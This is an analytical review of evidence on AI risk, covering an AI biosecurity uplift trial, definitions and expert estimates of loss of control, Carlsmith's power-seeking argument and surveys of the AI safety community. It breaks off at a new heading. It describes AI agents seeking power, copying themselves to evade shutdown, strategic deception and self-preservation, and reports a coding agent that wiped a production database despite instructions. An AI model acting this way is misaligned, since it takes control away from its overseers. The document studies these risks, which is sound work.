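Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The most useful new evidence comes from a reanalysis of the original trial's records by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a core task that only 12 of the 77 AI users had completed. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The first analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, so their low success rate seemed to show that they lacked practical skill.

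The participants' notebooks tell a different story. Many had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count suggests. (It may also be lower than 41% for a typical novice, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest.)

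Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models often gave wrong advice on this choice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters because novices don't know what to ask. These improvements make a larger benefit likely in a future trial, but they don't show how large it would be. More than half of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed.

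Other evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. On written biology tasks, novices with AI can match or beat experts, though AI often does better alone than with a novice asking the questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on some tasks relevant to misuse, including laboratory automation. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Users can still fail with accurate guidance, as the trial showed, but wrong advice is becoming a less plausible explanation for failure.

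### Whether hands-on skill is a real barrier

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a lack of practical experience would hinder someone who had good advice. They call this experience tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down and that people normally learn by doing the work or watching others do it.

Sceptics doubt that better answers from AI lead to success in the laboratory. Unlike experts, novices may not notice that advice is wrong or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues add that sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would explain why participants preferred YouTube. A real attacker would also have to do things that the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and combining the separate steps into one process. If only about 6% of novices could complete the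 simplified version with everything provided, far fewer should manage the full process.

Some sceptics go further and question how much attention the subject receives. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular concerns. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2024 conclusion is now two years old, and models have improved a great deal since. Arnold and Mauroni's argument is a fair warning against treating every conceivable attack as likely, but it doesn't show how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is.

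Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it.

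How much AI adds to the risk depends largely on that last claim. If an attacker needs only basic skills, hundreds of thousands of people already have them, and the main things preventing attacks are lack of interest, lack of information and the difficulty of getting materials. AI could then raise the risk a lot by supplying the information. If an attacker needs expert judgement, AI would have to replace years of experience, which is much harder to do through text.

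The trial gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues expected the easiest core task to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to do it. Many failures on another task began with a wrong choice made on a computer. Both results favour Jia and colleagues. But hardly anyone completed all three tasks, which supports the sceptics' main argument that an attacker has to get everything right.

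The few people who finished all three core tasks may be more informative than the average. Among people without AI, about 12% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after completing the easiest core task, and 18% completed the remaining task. If success at these two tasks were independent, about 2% (0.12 × 0.18) would have completed all three. In fact 6.6% did. This is only five people, but it suggests that some novices are much more capable than others. The risk depends on the most capable people who want to cause harm, and AI could help them more or less than it helps the average novice.

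The trial also leaves out people who already have the practical skill. In Righetti's model, a trained laboratory biologist is at least five times as likely to attempt an attack as a science graduate without that training. The model also has AI doubling the share of these biologists who could make a virus. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert users now. Such studies would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

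## Loss of control: what is meant and how likely experts think it is

In 2023 the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI systems at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Superforecasters who went through the same argument estimated 1%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave similar odds that such systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, but disagreed about whether humanity would then lose power permanently.

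### What counts as loss of control

AI systems are out of control when they act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Most problems with AI today do not meet both conditions. A chatbot that invents a court case is malfunctioning, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off. Cloning somebody's voice for fraud is misuse, because the AI system does what its user wants. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers has delegated a decision, but its managers are happy with the results and can take the decision back.

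Definitions of loss of control differ on harder cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. People regained control easily, so this was a malfunction. But the European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control more broadly, as people no longer being able to dependably steer, change or switch off a model. Stix and colleagues point out that the agent arguably meets this definition, since its user could not rely on it to follow instructions. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A forecaster using the European definition could therefore say that loss of control has already happened, while one using the Safety Report's definition might give it a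 5% chance this century.

Now suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers around the world and does honest online work to pay for them. Its developer wants to shut it down but can't find all the copies. The agent has done almost no damage, but this is still a loss of control, because the definition concerns whether people can correct the system. It would become a catastrophe only if the agent's behaviour changed.

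Stix and colleagues' own scheme has no obvious place for this agent. They sort events into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A deviation is minor and fairly easy to contain, while strict loss of control is as bad as extinction. A harmless agent that nobody can remove is minor but very hard to contain. When Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, they used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the plot could not have shown a scenario that was low on one and high on the other.

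Misuse can also turn into loss of control. Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its safety restrictions and has it attack a bank. The developer can't stop it, but the criminal can, so this is misuse. If the model then starts choosing its own targets and the criminal can't shut it down either, nobody controls it any more.

Loss of control is hardest to define when the handover is gradual. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in separating active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, while in the passive kind, people delegate decisions until the systems are too complex or opaque to oversee. If a government lets AI run its tax system and is content with that, the AI isn't acting against anyone's wishes.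 But if a later government wants to change course and nobody understands the system well enough to do so, that government has lost control, even though the AI never resisted. Most of the estimates below leave out passive loss of control.

Loss of control also differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Uuk and colleagues note that developers might still control a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures. The Delphi panel's figure of about 17% for catastrophic harm from misalignment by late 2030 is not an estimate for loss of control, because a misaligned system could do $100 billion of damage before its developer switched it off.

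### Why researchers gave the narrower risk a higher number

The 10% is the median answer from the 661 respondents whom AI Impacts asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 1,321 respondents asked about "future AI advances" gave a median of 5%, even though that broader cause includes the narrower one.

No individual was inconsistent, because Grace and colleagues showed each person only one version. Two random groups can differ by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation here. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. With standard deviations of 26 and 23 points, the standard error of that gap (roughly how large a gap chance alone tends to produce) is:

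√(26² / 661 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ 1.2 points

The observed gap is about 2.7 times as large, and a gap that size would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap in the 2022 survey was in the same direction, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%, but that survey had only about 150 people per version.

The medians exaggerate the difference because so many people gave round numbers. The wording probably caused the smaller difference that remains. Besides making the catastrophe easier to imagine, it may have led some respondents to assume that people couldn't control AI, and to estimate how likely that would be to cause extinction. Someone who sees a 25% chance that people lose control, and a 20% chance that this would end in extinction or disempowerment, should answer 5% to the intended question but 20% to the conditional one. If a fifth of respondents answered the conditional question instead, with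 these same estimates, the mean would rise by three points, about the size of the gap. The survey can't show whether this happened.

The 10% figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers consider loss of control more dangerous than the 5% figure suggests. But it is consistent with loss of control making up much of the risk they see, since their answers did not fall when the question left out every other cause.

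After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But other answers suggest that many doubt one common explanation of how control would be lost, which is that AI systems would seek power. When respondents rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was rated least likely and was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

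### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's argument, which he made while working at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, centres on power-seeking. An AI system that plans well has a reason to acquire money, computing power and protection against being switched off, because these make almost any goal easier to achieve. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might therefore try to stop people from containing the harm it causes, unlike a damaged nuclear plant, which contaminates its surroundings but doesn't resist the clean-up.

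The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
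2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build such systems. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised systems, which don't plan in this way, might do the same work.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway. Carlsmith thought that training systems not to show such behaviour might go a long way.
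4. High-impact failures (65%): some systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Smaller failures might come first and serve as a warning.
5. Disempowerment (40%): the problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): this is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying them gives:

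0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith did not consider this a precise figure. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Expecting advanced AI sooner can't easily explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would only raise the product to about 8%. He had probably also become more worried about another premise, or about scenarios the argument leaves out. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That probability has no deadline and isn't limited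 to power-seeking, so it isn't evidence of whether his estimate for 2070 has changed again.

### Where reviewers and superforecasters disagreed

Twelve outside reviewers gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's argument. Open Philanthropy then paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters do the same. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $231,000. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and updated their answers for the last time in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

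| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | About 3% | 1% |

(Between ten and twelve reviewers answered each question. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grouped some premises together, so the reviewers' medians for those premises leave him out.)

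The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first half of the argument. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they thought failures that do a trillion dollars of damage were much less likely than he did, which nearly cancels out the difference. With that step included, the superforecasters' medians imply a 10% chance and Carlsmith's probabilities imply 14%.

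Almost all of the remaining difference comes from the next two questions, whether disempowerment would happen and whether it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment was eight times the superforecasters', and the median reviewer's was ten times theirs. Carlsmith's probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe was also more than twice the superforecasters'.

Carlsmith considers that last premise largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record matters less. Someone might reject it because they think the AI systems would create a good future, or that humanity should have given them power anyway. But AI Impacts' survey counts permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction, which makes the premise true by definition. Without it, Carlsmith's probability would be 5.4% and the product of the superforecasters' medians would be 0.5%,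 so a tenfold gap remains.

The dispute over disempowerment is mostly about whether a trillion-dollar failure would serve as a warning and leave people able to correct the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer who put disempowerment at 20%, argued that correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems deceived people together for a long time. He expected people to have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems, and power to be spread among many rivals. Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who put disempowerment at 95%, doubted that society would respond adequately. Soares also thought that few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but too weak to take over. Carlsmith added that a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release and seek power only once other failures had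 weakened society, in which case the most dangerous systems would give no useful warning.

The reviewers' estimates differ enormously, which the median doesn't show. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, while Soares put it at more than 77%, almost four million times as high. Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave a probability of 0.1% to alignment being difficult and 0.5% to disempowerment.

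Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future. Both are fair reasons, but people who disagree with forecasters can almost always give them.

The superforecasters' 1% also covers only the period to 2070. In answer to a separate question, they gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. They put the chance of AGI existing by 2070 at 40%, which implies a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200 if the two medians can be combined.

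Researchers have since looked for some of the relevant behaviour in real AI systems. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of these, including strategic deception and self-preservation. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The evidence on whether AI can copy itself without help was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against it. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial settings, and Uuk and colleagues argue that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to run responsibly. The review therefore gives people who put the probability of disempowerment at 40% or at 5% little reason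 to change their estimates much.

### Does multiplying six numbers make the risk look too small?

Several critics objected to the structure of the argument. People are reluctant to give any single claim a probability close to 100%, so each additional premise tends to lower the result. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, while six at 98% multiply to 89%, and few people can reliably tell 90% from 98%. When estimating a later premise, people also struggle to imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, people have probably failed to heed earlier warnings, which makes it more likely that they will fail again. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, since a scientist might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

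Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland says he would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If several things have to go right, multiplying their probabilities would make safety, rather than catastrophe, look unlikely.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He also accepts that his premises don't cover every route to catastrophe, so he added a percentage point or two for the others. But in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that people who don't split a claim into premises can overlook how many things must all be true. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly may forget, for example, that somebody has to want to build such a system. Carlsmith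 also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Versions phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it.

This is a weak test, as Carlsmith partly admits, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The other respondents' answers are also inconclusive. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, as we would expect if the objection were right. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall answer, but the reviewers' medians multiply to about 9%, three times their median overall answer. Multiplying a group's medians can evidently err in either direction, so the superforecasters' 0.2% is not good evidence of a bias. A better test would randomly assign forecasters either to estimate the six premises or to give the overall probability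 directly.

The objection probably has some merit, and it is a reason to treat 5% as nearer the bottom of the range Carlsmith's views implied than the middle. But it doesn't explain why the superforecasters' estimate was lower than his, since both estimates used the same six premises.

### Which catastrophe, if there is one

A different approach is to assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and ask how it happened. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, put this to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents divided their probability among five scenarios and "other":

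- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world
- several AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from humanity
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic
- somebody deliberately misuses AI

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI. Of these, the scenario about easy-to-measure goals comes closest to a passive loss of control, so even safety researchers worried about much more than active loss of control.

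Although the medians were similar, individual respondents did not consider the scenarios equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and most people gave at least three of the options 10% or less. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die). The survey defined catastrophe very broadly. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the organisers confirmed that the definition was meant to include disasters that better use of AI could have prevented, and called the results only "signposts". The survey is now six years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest.

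Losing control could become more likely if AI took over AI research, because AI systems might then improve much faster, leaving people less time to notice and correct their faults. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Most of this disagreement disappeared when both groups were told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, with the experts' median at 20.5% and the superforecasters' at 18%.

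They still disagreed about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four events and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and assuming faster AI progress did not close the gap. As with Carlsmith's premises, the two groups agreed much more about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow. The study had only 18 participants, so the medians are imprecise. Also, none of the four events is itself a loss of control. Energy consumption could double, for example, because of an economic boom in which people kept control of AI.

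## The AI safety community: who belongs to it and what its members estimate

In February 2026, AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The medians among AI researchers in 2023 were between 5% and 10%. The main reason for the gap is probably that people who already expect a catastrophe are more likely to take up AI safety. Hearing the arguments seems to worry some newcomers, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts, and sceptics who spent eight weeks on the subject were barely affected.

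### What makes someone a member

The AI safety community is made up of people whose work or main interest is preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, and the organisations, funders and forums that connect them. It grew out of writing about existential risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of its later direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Critics said that such ties made the field ideologically uniform. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has since expanded into areas such as technical AI governance.

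The AI safety community has no membership list, so anyone who surveys it has to decide who belongs. They could go by a person's job, funding, beliefs, attendance at events or self-description, but some people would qualify by one of these criteria and not by another.

Yoshua Bengio won a Turing Award for work on neural networks and took up AI safety only late in his career. Judged by his current work, he is a member of the AI safety community, so citing him both as a member and as an outside expert who confirms what members say would count him twice. But his history is a small piece of evidence about how people come to worry about AI, since he presumably didn't go into AI research because he feared it.

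A safety researcher at an AI company also passes the job test but would fail a test based on funding from AI safety donors, because the company pays their salary. A test based on beliefs might exclude this person too, since some people who work on safety think the risk is fairly low.

The results are reversed for a biosecurity specialist whose grant comes from a foundation that also funds AI safety. Under the funding test, this person is a member even if their work is on detecting outbreaks and has nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also funded the debate described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Participants received an hourly wage, so the test would also make members of nine superforecasters whom the organisers had recruited for their scepticism. Shared funding is therefore a poor definition of membership,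 though it is a reason to check for conflicts of interest.

Beliefs are an even worse test of membership. If only people who expect a catastrophe count as members, their estimates will be high by definition, and we can't learn anything from surveying them. The test would also include a large share of ordinary AI researchers, since between 38% and 51% of those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the risk at 10% or more.

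Attendance is easy to check, but it depends on whom the organisers invited. Asking people how they describe themselves is also easy, but they use the labels inconsistently. One sceptic in the Open Philanthropy debate objected to calling the other group "concerned" because he or she was concerned about the risk too. Many people who worry about the harm AI does today call their field AI ethics and might not describe themselves as working on safety.

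The most useful test of membership is a person's job or main interest, because it doesn't depend on their risk estimate. It includes Bengio and the company employee, and it excludes the biosecurity specialist unless their work is mainly about AI.

The views of people in the AI safety community are not independent of one another, however a survey defines the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who described close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. If 59 people have read the same essays and discussed them with each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 59 people who had formed their views separately.

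### The Summit survey of February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk work. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 event, and 59 of them let their answers be published. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

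A quarter of these leaders put the risk at 14% or less. Nearly half of AI researchers in 2023 gave at least 10% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment from AI, so the two groups' estimates overlap a lot. An estimate of 20% would be unusually high among AI researchers but slightly lower than is typical among the Summit's leaders.

The attendees' comments show that they had different futures in mind, so the 25% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger danger. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and was mostly thinking of the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear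 war after civilisation collapses.

Differences in when attendees expect highly capable AI don't explain much of the disagreement either. The median attendee gave even odds that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, even that could be due to chance.

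When asked how the field should change its priorities, 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. That doesn't mean they considered such takeovers unlikely, because the question was about where additional effort would help, and the field already puts a lot of effort into misalignment.

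Critics within the field questioned how well the Summit represented it. One guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that organisers were inviting people with similar views, giving them essays by prominent members of the same group and then reporting that leaders agreed. The organisers acknowledged some effect of this kind, but said that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

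Another critic listed several groups whose leading thinkers might be missing, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academics in machine learning. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. Inviting more people from MIRI would probably raise the median and inviting more academics would probably lower it, so it isn't clear whether the 25% is too high or too low.

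### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran an earlier survey of the community in May 2021. It went to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and 44 replied (38%). Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

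| Reason | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |

"Drastically less" is vague, and respondents could have set very different thresholds. Bensinger later said that losing 10% of the future's potential value would count as an existential catastrophe, while others reserve the term for losing most of it. A respondent could also count a future far better than the present if it falls well short of what was possible.

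Estimates varied greatly between organisations. On the second question, the median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. Only five people gave MIRI as their employer. Excluding them and the people who named no employer would lower the overall median from 30% to 26% and the mean from about 40% to 28%.

The August 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, sent to many of the same organisations, found a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23% for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. These estimates are lower than Bensinger's, even though the survey's definition included deliberate misuse and should have produced higher ones. One possible reason is that respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Clarke and colleagues also invited people from a wider range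 of organisations, and Bensinger's respondents may have known that he considered the risk high.

Two surveys of similar people less than a year apart had medians of 10% and 30%. The difference between Bensinger's 30% and the Summit's 25% is much smaller, so we can't tell from it whether the community has become less worried.

Bensinger had also predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome close to the one in his first question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did so (58%). Opinion may have changed in those four years, but members may also overestimate how much their colleagues agree with them.

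### Joining because of worry, or worrying because of study

One explanation for the gap with other researchers is selection: people who are already worried about a catastrophe are more likely to join the field. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 3%. If half of the worried researchers and 2% of the others move into AI safety, the field gains 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones. The median estimate will then be 30% among those who moved and 3% among those who didn't, even though nobody has changed their mind.

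The other explanation is learning. Perhaps the arguments are good, most AI researchers have never looked at them closely, and those who do become more worried. This would produce the same gap and, like selection, would also fit AI Impacts' survey, where the median was 9% among researchers who had thought more about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

Selection can also affect which arguments people encounter. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments for AI risk, while nobody has put the same effort into arguments against it. People who find the case absurd usually leave and work on something else, so the best version of their objections may never be written. A fair-minded newcomer who reads everything available could conclude that the worried side has won the argument, just as someone who reads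 mostly Christian apologists might conclude that they have an answer to everything.

This argument can't show that the worried side is wrong, since more people also wrote detailed defences of evolution than attacks on it, and evolution is true. Sempere put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% and objected mainly to estimates of 70% or more.

Selection could also make the estimates of other AI researchers too optimistic. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career building it. The gap might exist because worried people join the safety community, avoid the rest of the profession, or both.

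To separate selection from learning, someone would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and survey everyone again years later, including those who had lost interest. Nobody seems to have done this, but three smaller studies each test part of this question.

### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which researchers who knew more about AI safety were less inclined to dismiss the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field had also attended.

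Field found two clusters of opinion. Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that claims of catastrophic risk were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are correlations between answers, so they don't show that experts fall into two separate camps with nobody in between.

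Many respondents knew little about the field's basic ideas. One of these, "instrumental convergence", is the idea behind Carlsmith's argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. Only 21% said they knew the term fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, explaining about 5% of the variation).

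The largest difference concerned "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew this term well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

This comparison involves few people, and some of the difference comes from professional safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs. There were apparently only seven of them, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, and their average on the off-switch statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. About 25 respondents knew "scalable oversight" well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If all seven safety researchers were among the 25, about 22% of the other 18 agreed, which is still lower than 41% but depends on those four people.

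Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this, because people who find the idea of AI catastrophe silly have little reason to learn the research's terminology. Knowing a term is also different from having weighed the argument behind it. A researcher may well have considered whether AI would resist being switched off without ever hearing the phrase "instrumental convergence".

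Field ran one experiment that avoids the problem. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what months of study would do.

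### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week debate, funded by Open Philanthropy, between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers found the concerned participants through recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff and a wider search for AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, and had to summarise each other's views.

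| Group | Median risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was tiny. A comfortable world under permanent AI control would not count, so the project's 25% covers a narrower set of outcomes than the Summit's 25%.

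The sceptics hardly became more worried after 80 hours of work, which suggests that learning may not be the main explanation. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason they changed so little, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned participants moved more, with six lowering their estimates and none raising them. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

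Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how much this shows. The organisers chose the sceptics for their scepticism after a four-month tournament in which they had already heard some of the arguments, so anyone those arguments had persuaded would not have qualified. One reader replied that the result was still informative, because the sceptics could have found flaws in their earlier thinking and raised their estimates by a few percentage points. Both points seem right. The result is evidence that more argument won't persuade committed sceptics, but not that it would fail to persuade a typical AI researcher.

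The small change is also roughly what a consistent sceptic would have predicted. If your estimate is 0.1%, you can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that you will soon raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't always change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

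Above all, the project can't show how the concerned participants first became concerned. They may have been sceptics who read the arguments and changed their minds years before the study began.

### An evening at Harvard

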